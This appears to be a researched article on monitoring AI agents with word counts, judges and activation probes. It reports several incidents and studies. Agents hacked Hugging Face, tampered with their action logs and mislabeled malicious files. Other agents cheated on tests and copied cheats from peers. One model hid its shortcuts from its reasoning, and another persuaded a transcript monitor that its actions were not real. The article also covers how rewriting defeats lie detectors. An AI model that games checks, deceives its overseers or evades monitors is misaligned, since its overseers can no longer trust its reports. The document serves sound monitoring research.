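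Anthropic first said in July that the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about belief from what the models wrote. When researchers interrupted replays of the run to ask Mythos 5 about real-world harm, it admitted the possibility in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when they described the answer as a private note. Some of its answers also contradicted each other. The model may therefore not have been entirely sincere, though Anthropic found no sign that it knew its reasoning was misleading.

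### Plans in plain words, doubts without hedges

At around its 67th action, Mythos 5 wrote down its plan to publish the software, and it carried out the plan more than 1,300 actions later. A reader who knew that the internet was real would have had many hours to intervene.

Counting the model's hedges would not have helped, because the sentences that described the environment as simulated contained none. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in those sentences and found patterns associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. This is the closest the assessment comes to a hedge count. Anthropic considers this evidence weak because the tool only scores single words. If it is right, the model had some doubt that its style didn't show.

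The model could also express doubt without changing what it did. Researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays, much as it had without the new evidence. A monitor that tracked expressions of doubt would have registered a large change even though the danger was about the same.

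The research model behaved differently. It backed off in every replay when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and in none when the statement said the environment was simulated. So the same expression of doubt could be a good sign in one model and meaningless in another from the same developer.

These runs contained plenty of text. The research model wrote roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real before it attacked anyone, more than enough to measure its rate of "I" or "not". It is less clear why those rates should have changed. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against its practice target, as instructed, before it found a real company with nearly the same name. According to its reasoning, it was still doing the exercise, so it had little reason to start writing differently.

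Harmful runs were also rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs for its July account and found three incidents, involving six runs. A style monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would still raise about 1,400 false alarms, or about 235 for each harmful run.

Explicit statements don't guarantee that a monitor will catch the harm either. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A program that counts words has the advantage that it can't be persuaded this way, but it would need some other sign to detect.

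Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can count its words. This one transcript can show whether the model's style changed around the 67th action, but not how often the same change occurs in harmless runs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a much larger incident. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI ran thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many had impossible exercises, so they looked for ways to fool the grading program.

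The agents stated their motives openly. METR had a language model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about the grading program or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as trying to help their peers. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but many of the agents' own sentences are explicit. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

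On the morning of July 9, about 45 hours before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, an agent noticed a restricted dataset there and considered asking the others for login credentials. That is a long lead time for the group as a whole, but agents that found the message board during the attack quickly joined the attack, so a monitor that watched them one at a time would have had much less warning.

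An agent's moral hesitation was a poor predictor of what it would do next. METR found that such concerns rarely limited the agents' behaviour, although one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another decided not to delete or restart anything. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Most of the deception in this incident was aimed at a grading program, not at people. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's dataset wanted to tamper with the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in small tests. They believed the program would read the record, and they openly discussed how to fool it in their reasoning. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a separate account of its agents' break-ins, also found that some had tried to conceal their behaviour.

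The clearest attempts to mislead people were harmless-sounding labels on malicious files, such as "standalone metadata test". That label has three content words and no function words, so counting pronouns or hedges could not reveal the deception. A reader would have to compare the label with the file.

### Obeying the collective

Some agents also yielded to other agents. One promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of passing, reasoning, "We should obey collective," but then tried to put it off. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already lost its chance of passing and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its gut was against running the experiment, but decided to go ahead. METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

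This looks like deference, though the agent was given a reason and may have found it a good one. The word "obey" signals deference without any need to count words.

Pronouns would be misleading signals in these incidents. In the reasoning that METR quotes, an agent often calls itself "we". One agent, deciding whether to end its own run early, wrote that this "yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" Here "team" means the group and "our" means the agent alone, so a monitor that took "we" or "our" as a sign of high rank or group loyalty would misread the sentence.

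METR's report is unsuitable for word counts because OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, and METR paraphrased the others. The paraphrases usually have "I", whereas the verbatim snippets tend to have "we" or omit the subject, so a count of "I" would mostly measure how METR paraphrases.

The agents' messages to each other are strings of words joined by underscores, and a program like LIWC might treat each string as one long unknown word. The first message on the main board has seven parts, and only one, "no", is a function word.

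METR used fixed text patterns to sort messages into types such as questions, results and files. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but messages that shared information, mostly about ways to cheat, later became dominant. This sorting is the closest METR's investigation came to measuring wording, but it tracks the purpose of the messages and is weak evidence of the writers' stance.

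### A denial after the act

An agent's deception can come too late to warn of a harmful act. For example, an agent might take a routine instruction as permission to switch off a safety check, and only later deny having switched it off.

A perfect lie detector could expose this agent and perhaps prevent further harm, but it couldn't prevent the original act. The denial is an explicit statement, so the simplest check is to compare it with the log of the agent's actions. If the agent has lost track of what it did, its denial is a mistake, and there is no deception for its style to reveal.

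It would be more useful to catch the agent's earlier misreading of its instruction. OpenAI has built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole trajectory for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint. The monitor can pause the session before the agent goes further.

### Cheating learned from other agents

The agents at Hugging Face cited their peers as a reason to continue, but an agent's stated reason may not be the real one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the influence of peers in 17 experiments. They used programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any problem they couldn't solve.

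Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. But Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs, reported the faulty test every time.

The agents may have been deferring to the group's apparent approval, despite an explicit rule. In their reasoning, they often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat. Adding one line to the record to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

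But 68 percent is still a high rate of copying for a cheat that the group has disowned. Vaid suggests that agents also learned from the record a method that worked when every honest solution had failed. The agents that copied it were therefore not necessarily deferring to anyone.

Endorsing the cheat in the chat made little difference, but warning against it reduced cheating. When the cheater endorsed the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it did not. When an honest agent posted a warning instead, only 18 did. The shared record in this experiment did not mark the cheat as accepted, yet most agents copied it without any encouragement in the chat. A monitor that looked for agents urging others to cheat would therefore have missed this copying.

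Measures of accommodation would have the same difficulty, because the agent was influenced by a file of other agents' code, not by anyone it was answering. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written its own code, so the agents copied only the idea.

Vaid identified cheating from the submitted code, not from the agents' wording, but the design would suit a word count well. After seeing one accepted cheat, 58 percent of the agents running one OpenAI model cheated, though all of them had the same instructions and the same set of problems. Researchers could compare what the cheating and non-cheating agents wrote before submitting their code, first with explicit mentions of the cheat's acceptance left in and then with those sentences removed. Any remaining difference would be a shift in style that a reader might have missed.

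## Word counts compared with model judges and activation probes

Most studies of human liars compared word counts with guessing or with untrained readers. A company that runs AI agents has better alternatives, since it can have a second language model judge each transcript and, if it hosts the agent's model, train an activation probe on the model's internal states. A word count is worth adding only if it performs nearly as well as these monitors, detects harm that they miss, or makes them cheaper to run.

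McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimated that their probe performs about 16,000 operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for a judge with 70 billion parameters, because the probe reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed while answering. Counting words takes even less computation, but both methods take a negligible amount compared with the judge. The main practical advantage of a word count over a probe is therefore that it needs only the text, so it works even on a model that the company rents from a provider and can't look inside.

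### What these classifiers count

Most of the experiments used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) instead of LIWC's categories. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that TF-IDF turns each text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is how often the word occurs in the text, adjusted down if most texts contain the word and up if few do. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each word. Many probes are the same kind of classifier trained on internal states instead of word counts, so comparing the two shows how much the internal states add.

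TF-IDF gives function words less weight because they appear in most texts. A common version of the formula multiplies the count of a word found in 10 of 1,000 texts by a factor over five times as large as for a word found in 990 of them, so an occurrence of "payroll" counts for far more than an occurrence of "the". The classifier can still learn from function words, but the formula gives more weight to rare words, which are nearly always content words. Strong results with TF-IDF are therefore good evidence that wording as a whole is informative, but only weak evidence that pronouns and articles are.

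### Recognising a capitulation

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared a TF-IDF classifier with a probe on replies in which a model did or didn't give way to a user. In each conversation, the user stated a falsehood or a strong opinion, the assistant disagreed, and the user objected with a short phrase such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B then wrote the assistant's next reply. For each model and kind of claim, the researchers kept 500 replies that GPT-5 labelled as giving way and 500 that it labelled as not giving way. The table gives each method's AUROC.

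| Model and kind of claim | Word classifier | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama, facts | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The word classifier came within 0.01 to 0.08 of the probe, but the researchers had made the task unusually easy. They first had another model cut each reply down to the part that best showed whether the assistant had given way. They also dropped replies that fitted neither label, which made up 24 percent of Gemma's replies about opinions. The remaining text often began with a stock phrase, such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" when the assistant gave way or "Okay, I understand you disagree" when it didn't. In an agent's ordinary messages, such a phrase might be one sentence among many.

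The classifier's input also included the capitulation, so it could detect a change of position but not predict one. The same is true of the concession phrases in *Who Flips?*.

The word classifier may not work on kinds of capitulation it wasn't trained on. A Llama probe trained on replies about facts had an AUROC of only 0.61 on replies about opinions, compared with 0.92 for a probe trained on opinions. Baez and colleagues didn't run this test on the word classifier.

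### New data and missing keywords

McKenzie and colleagues tested how well a word classifier and an activation probe recognised high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained both on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six collections from other sources, including medical transcripts and messages about mental health. The word classifier did far worse than the probe, whose average AUROC was about 0.92.

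The comparison was somewhat unfair to the word classifier. In some of the training messages, words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the correct label, so the researchers used a simple word classifier to find and remove those messages. This was sensible preparation for training a probe, but it removed the easiest clues for the word classifier. Single words could also skew the probe's ratings. It rated a message about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency".

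A classifier that needs more compute doesn't always generalize better to new data. *Baszta* (2026), a study of harmful content in Polish, compared a word-based classifier with a fine-tuned language model. Averaged over categories of harm, the word-based classifier scored 0.868 on familiar data and 0.462 on a new collection, while the language model scored 0.911 and 0.496. Both scores fell by nearly half, though the language model kept a small lead.

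*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) made standard tests harder in two ways. One version removed every test example containing any of the word classifier's 50 most predictive words. The other used positive and negative examples with similar vocabularies. Lee and Kondor trained the probe in the table on one Qwen model and applied it to a smaller one, without using any labelled examples from the smaller model.

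| Task | Method | Standard test | Without top 50 words | Matched vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Words | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaks | Words | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
| | Probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |
| Sentiment | Words | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to break its rules.)

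Lee and Kondor conclude that standard tests overstate how robust word classifiers are, because the same distinctive words appear in the training and test data. The toxicity results support this. But for jailbreaks, the word classifier beat the probe on both versions of the test, and both scores fell by about 0.15 when the vocabulary was matched, so the standard test overstated the probe's robustness about as much as the word classifier's.

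The jailbreak cells are blank because every jailbreak in the test data contained at least one of the 50 words, so none remained. Lee and Kondor take this as a sign that jailbreaks in this collection have a distinctive vocabulary. That is plausible, but the list may also include fairly common words, and a long prompt is likely to contain at least one by chance.

The word classifier also needed many labelled examples. Its AUROC for toxicity on the standard test was only 0.67 with 25 examples. It rose to 0.84 with 500, about 38 of which were toxic. An operator would probably have to find and confirm dozens of harmful runs before training a similar classifier for its agents.

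### Is it the topic or the function words?

A classifier that uses every word can succeed without detecting stance. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes word lists derived automatically from models' refusals and from their compliance with harmful requests. The refusal list included "cannot" and "harmful", but also "energy", "sleep" and "cooking". The last three presumably reflect the subjects of the prompts, and they would be useless on a different set of prompts.

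A classifier can also learn the wrong aspect of style, so removing topic words isn't enough. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) used a TF-IDF classifier to identify replies in which a model had complied with a jailbreak. The classifier responded mainly to instructional style, which an agent also uses when it explains how to restore a backup.

An experiment on authorship suggests how to test what function words contribute. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on each of three altered versions of authors' texts. The first version replaced every function word with a placeholder, the second replaced every content word, and the third kept only each word's part of speech. Content words and function words both helped to identify the author.

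The same approach would work on agent runs that researchers have already labelled as harmful or harmless. They would train one classifier on the full text, one on function words alone and one on content words alone, then test all three on tasks not used in training. If the function-word classifier did nearly as well as the full-text one, topic couldn't explain its success. If it fell to chance while the content-word classifier did well, the signal would come from what the agents were writing about.

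Several details would affect the result:

- The researchers should fix the list of function words in advance. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) used the 27 most common words in its texts, because content words such as "life" began to appear soon after. A list that short would probably leave out "except" and "without", which looked promising for false reports, so a full dictionary category may be better.
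- They should use plain frequencies, because the TF-IDF adjustment favours rare words.
- They should include a classifier that knows only the length of each text, as *Linear Probes Transfer* did. If harmful runs are simply longer, this classifier will do well too.

Function words can also reveal a stock phrase. The opening "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies" becomes "You are ___ ___ to ___ me! My ___" when its content words are removed. The pattern is still easy to recognise, and a classifier could learn it without detecting any broader change in style. Researchers who want an early warning should therefore use only text the agent wrote before it conceded or acted.

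None of these comparisons of word classifiers with judges or probes included a classifier that used only function words, so they don't show whether pronouns, articles and negations alone would come close to the AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 that Baez and colleagues found for all words.

### Judging a transcript and forecasting an act

A monitor can understand a transcript very well and still fail to predict what the agent will do. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) tested these two abilities separately. An agent running on Llama 3.3 70B read a board of messages from other agents, then made a decision, such as whether to turn off a monitoring system.

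On 2,520 harmful boards, the messages together supported a forbidden action. Another 2,520 boards were decoys in which the names didn't match, so the messages didn't together support the action. For example, one message might say that the logs went to a system called Kestrel, while another announced maintenance on a different system called Harrow.

Chidichimo showed several judges each board and the agent's policy, and asked how likely the messages were to lead to the forbidden action. He also calculated an action probability, which is the probability that the agent's own model gives to the forbidden action, relative to the permitted one, just before the agent chooses. The table shows how well each score did on two questions.

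| Score | Is the board harmful or a decoy? | Will the agent take the forbidden action? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra as judge | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 4 Argon as judge | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| The agent's action probability | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The judges were good at identifying harmful boards. The agent acted more often on those boards than on decoys, which is enough to explain the judges' 0.68 on the second question, whether the agent would act. Within each type of board, their predictions of whether it would act were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.49 on harmful boards and 0.50 and 0.51 on decoys.

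As Chidichimo acknowledges, the action probability did well partly because it comes from the same model that then makes the decision, based on the same messages. Calculating it is closer to reading off a choice the model has nearly made than to forecasting one. The operator must also name the action in advance and be able to see the model's probabilities.

Judges did better in less scripted tasks, where agents wrote their own messages and broke a rule in 503 of 4,200 decisions. Astra and Gemini each had an AUROC of 0.96 before seeing the agent's decision and about 1.00 after seeing it. The 0.96 was partly easy to achieve because one of the two tasks produced no violations. On the other task, the judges scored 0.93 and 0.94.

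Good ranking by a judge did not guarantee a usable alarm. When Chidichimo set each judge's alarm threshold on ordinary episodes and applied it to episodes in which the agents faced incentives or pressure, Gemini caught 66 percent of the violations and Astra caught 1 percent. An alarm that combined the action probability with a check on which messages supported the action caught 81 percent, and 99 percent of its alarms were correct. But it gave warnings only immediately before the decision.

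The study didn't include word counts. They would probably be poor at telling harmful boards from decoys, because changing a name doesn't change the function words. The study also doesn't address whether an agent's own earlier wording could help forecast its decision.

### What happens when harm is rare

Most of these experiments used balanced data, with roughly as many positive examples as negative ones. Harmful agent runs are much rarer. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and that a rule flags 29.8 percent of the harmful runs and 16.6 percent of the harmless ones. (These are the shares of deceptive and truthful answers that contained a hedge in RogueAI, the interrogation game.) The rule would flag

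- 0.298 × 100 ≈ 30 harmful runs
- 0.166 × 99,900 ≈ 16,583 harmless runs.

About one alarm in 550 would be correct, compared with one in 1,000 for runs picked at random. At ten minutes per transcript, checking all the alarms would take about 2,770 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The alarms would still miss 70 harmful runs.

Better monitors have the same problem. The next table assumes the same 100,000 runs and thresholds that flag 1 percent of harmless runs. The first two rows show the alarms expected at the sycophancy word classifier's lowest and highest AUROC, assuming that the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width. The last two rows use the rates that McKenzie and colleagues measured for high-stakes conversations.

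| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, AUROC 0.84 | 18 | 999 | 1.8% |
| Word classifier, AUROC 0.97 | 63 | 999 | 5.9% |
| Activation probe | 43 | 999 | 4.1% |
| Best model judge | 55 | 999 | 5.2% |

In every row, at least 94 percent of alarms would be false. The rows come from different tasks, so they don't show which kind of monitor is best. For half of the probe's alarms to be correct, it would have to catch its 43 harmful runs while flagging at most 43 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.04 percent. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, so it is a poor guide to performance at such a strict one. Measuring a rate this low also takes many runs, because a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.04 percent would produce only about four false alarms in 10,000 harmless runs.

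### How many words it takes to notice a change

A count of a single kind of word also needs a lot of text. Suppose an agent normally uses "I" for 4 percent of its words, and the rate rises to 5 percent when it becomes deferential. The operator wants to catch 80 percent of deferential runs and is willing to flag 2.5 percent of the others. If every word is an independent draw, the number of words needed is

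n = [(1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / 0.01]² ≈ 3,200.

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent, the 0.84 corresponds to catching 80 percent of deferential runs, and the 0.01 is the size of the change. At 40 words per command, 3,200 words is about 80 commands.

The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the agent's usual rate exactly. A large collection of harmless runs from the same model and kind of task would give a close estimate. If the operator instead compared one stretch of text with an earlier stretch of equal length, each would need about 6,700 words. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent also raises the number of words needed, to about 6,200 when the usual rate is known.

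Words in the same message aren't independent. A message that says "I will check the log, and then I will restart the job" uses "I" twice for one reason. If each message has m words, and ρ is the correlation between one word in a message being "I" and another being "I", the number of words needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40-word messages and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so 3,200 words becomes about 9,500. The 0.05 is only an illustration, and an operator would have to measure the actual correlation.

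A larger change would be much easier to detect, because the number of words needed falls roughly with the square of the change. If "I" doubled from 4 to 8 percent of words, about 240 independent words would be enough. But none of the agent studies has so far shown a shift that large before a harmful act.

### Adding up evidence during a run

A monitor can update its estimate after every message instead of waiting for thousands of words, but it needs a sensible way to combine evidence across messages. Raising an alarm at the first hedge would cause too many false alarms. If 16.6 percent of harmless messages contain a hedge and messages are independent, 97 percent of harmless runs will contain at least one hedge after 20 messages.

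Repeating an ordinary significance test as the text grows also fails, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested this on streams of ratings used to check whether an automated judge had changed. A standard test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent, repeated after every new rating, raised an alarm in 67 to 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed. A test designed for continuous checking did so in 3 percent.

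Such tests often use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed text in a harmful run divided by its probability in a harmless one. With the RogueAI rates, each message with a hedge multiplies the ratio by 0.298 / 0.166 ≈ 1.80, and each message without one by 0.702 / 0.834 ≈ 0.84. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 1/α, the chance that a harmless run ever triggers it is at most α, however long the run lasts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes this rule, which requires the probabilities in the ratio to be correct.

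For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the ratio has to reach 100. In a harmful run, 29.8 percent of messages raise the ratio and the rest lower it, so its logarithm rises by about 0.053 per message on average. Reaching 100 takes ln(100) / 0.053, or about 86 messages, and many agents would have finished their task by then. The 1 percent rate applies to each run, so 99,900 harmless runs could produce up to about 1,000 false alarms.

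Dependence between messages makes this slower. Suppose an agent is unsure whether a file is in use and hedges about it in five messages in a row. If a monitor treats those hedges as independent, they multiply the ratio by about 19. If the last four only repeat the first, the correct factor is close to 1.8. A monitor that doesn't correct for this will raise too many false alarms, but correcting for it takes more messages. As a rough guide, if each message's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with every further message, a long run contains about a third as much evidence as the same number of independent messages. The monitor would then need roughly 260 messages instead of the 86.

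An operator can estimate the dependence from earlier runs. *E-valuator* (2025) presents a method that takes step-by-step scores from any monitor, compares their patterns in successful and failed runs, and sets a threshold that controls false alarms. In tests on six datasets and three agents, it controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than simpler ways of setting a threshold. An operator could apply it to word counts as easily as to a judge's ratings. This would make the false-alarm rate more predictable, but if the counts contain little information, it will catch few harmful runs.

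The calculation so far also assumes that the agent's style has been different since its first message. If the agent behaves normally for 80 messages and then changes, those 80 messages lower the logarithm of the ratio by about 3.7, and the monitor needs roughly 70 extra messages to bring the ratio back to its starting value. The monitor could avoid this delay by never letting the ratio fall below 1, but it would then lose the guarantee that limits false alarms however long the run is.

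A signal can appear at different points in different models. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained small models to game their success criteria and used probes to score every token of their reasoning. The signal was strongest early and then faded in a Llama model, but grew towards the end in a Qwen model. The probes were trained to distinguish models trained to cheat from ordinary ones, so they may partly have detected the training itself. Still, a monitor that checked only the first few hundred words would have worked much better on the Llama model than on the Qwen model.

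### Choosing which transcripts to read first

A word count too weak to justify an alarm can still help reviewers choose which transcripts to read. Suppose they have time for 1,000 of the 100,000 runs. They would find one harmful run on average if they chose at random, and 1.8 if they chose at random among the runs flagged by the hedge rule. If they read the 1,000 runs scored highest by a classifier with an AUROC of 0.84, they would find about 18. Ranking the runs takes almost no compute and doesn't add to the number of transcripts they read.

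The same classifier could select runs for a model judge to read. The highest-scoring fifth of runs would contain about 71 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose the judge catches 55 percent of harmful runs and flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

| Procedure | Runs the judge reads | Harmful runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 100,000 | 55 | 999 |
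| Judge reads the top fifth | about 20,000 | 39 | 200 |

The filter cuts the judge's cost by about 80 percent and removes most of the false alarms, but it misses 16 harmful runs that the judge would have caught. Those misses may be acceptable when the harm is a rude reply to a customer, but not when it is a deleted backup. To protect backups, the company would do better to have the judge read every run that contains a delete command.

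McKenzie and colleagues found that combining monitors can also improve accuracy. They had a probe score every conversation, sent those with middling scores to a language model, and averaged the two scores. Most pairs of monitors did better than either monitor alone, which suggests the two made different mistakes. They chose middling scores to make the best use of a fixed budget, and don't recommend that rule for a real monitoring system. Someone looking for rare harmful runs would usually start with the highest scores.

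A word count might complement a judge in the same way, because it doesn't assess reasoning and so can't be misled by it, as a judge was by Mythos 5's. Nobody appears to have tested whether function-word counts catch harmful runs that judges miss. An operator could find out by reading some runs that the judge rated safe, half of them chosen by the word count and half at random. If both halves contained the same share of harmful runs, the count would add nothing. The operator could also use the random half to estimate how much harm the whole system was missing.

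## How style signals change when text is rewritten or models are retrained

A word count tuned on an agent's past runs may not work as a signal on later ones. By then, another model may be summarising the agent's messages before anyone reads them, or the operator may have given the agent a friendlier manner. Someone may have told the agent to appear more certain than it is, or its developer may have trained it in a way that rewards a low alarm score. All of these can change the counts, but they don't all weaken the signal equally.

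The invented messages below show how easily the counts can change while the stance stays the same. In each version, the agent deletes backups it suspects are still in use.

| Version | Message | "I" | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own words | "I think the backups may still be in use, but I will delete them now." | 2 of 15 words | 2 |
| Another model's summary | "The backups may still be in use but will be deleted now." | 0 of 12 words | 1 |
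| A cheerful house style | "We're clearing those old backups now, though they might still be in use!" | 0 of 13 words | 1 |

### Paraphrasing with no intent to deceive

Rewriting has already distorted one set of agent transcripts, since METR's paraphrases of the Hugging Face agents changed their pronouns.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, measured how paraphrasing affects a lie detector. They used a collection of statements in which some people described a memorable event from their own lives and others made up a story from a short summary of such an event. A neural classifier trained on about 4,500 of these statements was 78 percent accurate on 505 others. That is fairly typical, since a meta-analysis they cite found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent across 3,653 models.

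The researchers then had Llama 3.3 paraphrase statements while keeping their meaning and length roughly the same. The instructions did not mention deception. After a single paraphrase, the classifier labeled 35.4 percent of the lies as true but reclassified only 0.8 percent of the truths as lies.

The choice of statements exaggerates the effect of paraphrasing, because the researchers used only those that the classifier had originally labeled correctly with at least 80 percent confidence. Some of these probably scored so high because of accidents of wording. Rewording removes the accidents, so extreme scores would tend to become less extreme (regression to the mean) even if paraphrasing had no tendency to make text look true. And because the classifier had labeled every statement correctly, any changed label had to be an error.

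After paraphrasing, the classifier's confidence in its original verdict fell by an average of 32 percentage points for lies and 1 point for truths. The researchers selected both groups in the same way, so both should have drifted back towards the middle. The truths hardly moved, which suggests that paraphrasing also pushed text towards "true" and cancelled their drift. If both groups had the same drift and the same push, each effect would be about 16 points, and drift would explain about half of the fall for lies. The real share is probably smaller, because a truth that already scores 95 percent has little room to rise.

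The 35.4 percent figure also doesn't apply to lies in general, because lies that the classifier had detected with less confidence would need a smaller change to go undetected.

The experiment tested only one classifier, and even without rewriting, its accuracy on other material (hotel reviews, opinions, people's stated plans and trial transcripts) was between 51 and 59 percent. The classifier also processes whole sentences instead of counting categories of words, so the experiment doesn't show how much rewriting would weaken a count of pronouns or hedges as a signal.

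Simple classifiers using 30 linguistic features were about 80 percent accurate at distinguishing original statements from versions that people or Llama had deliberately altered. An operator might therefore be able to tell when another model has rewritten a message, but this wouldn't identify lies, because models rewrite honest messages too. It would be safer to run the monitor on the agent's original text.

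### A new manner of writing

An operator can change an agent's style without meaning to hide anything, for example by shortening its system prompt or asking it to sound more receptive. Such a change may shift all the counts without removing the difference between honest and deceptive text. Suppose a terser style halved the share of answers with a hedge in RogueAI, from 29.8 to 14.9 percent for the deceptive agent and from 16.6 to 8.3 percent for the truthful one. Deceptive answers would still be 1.8 times as likely to contain a hedge, but an operator who kept the old threshold would get fewer alarms and might conclude that the agents were behaving better.

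The operator could correct the threshold by collecting new harmless runs, but the signal would still be weaker because hedges would be rarer. A monitor that adds up evidence across messages would need about 195 messages to raise an alarm, rather than 86.

Paraphrasing was worse for Pfründer's classifier because it shifted the scores of lies toward those of truths, which did not change. This narrows the gap that any threshold depends on.

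### Instructions to appear otherwise

When Pfründer and colleagues prompted Llama to get the classifier to label lies as true, Llama succeeded with 53.8 percent of the lies on the first attempt and 90.6 percent within ten attempts.

An agent could also be told to control how its private reasoning looks, and some models are good at this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. An operator may therefore rely on an agent's reasoning without knowing that the agent can alter it. The score doesn't show whether the model could keep its rate of "I" steady while doing something harmful, which is a more specific skill.

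GPT-5 failed to lower its coordination score when Vijjini and colleagues told it to, but the score was already close to chance and had little room to fall. The result is therefore weak evidence that models have trouble controlling function words. The same instruction would be a better test on one of the models that scored around 7.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can change what a model writes without anyone intending it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a solution that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

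In the passage that Cheng quotes, terms related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the features of the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start.

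| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model mentioned only about 10 percent fewer shortcuts, so most of the 61 percent drop in vocabulary must have another cause. It may have written less about each shortcut or used blander words. A monitor that counted these terms would have reported a large improvement even though the model's behaviour got somewhat worse.

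The penalty is the likely cause, because the frequency of the terms stayed about the same throughout a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning.

The terms that became rarer were words about cheating, which are mostly content words. The figures don't show what happened to the model's pronouns, negations and hedges. Google could check by counting these words in reasoning from the start and end of both runs. If function words still distinguished shortcuts from honest solutions at the end, they would have remained a useful signal under pressure that made the more obvious words much less useful.

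### Training with a lie detector

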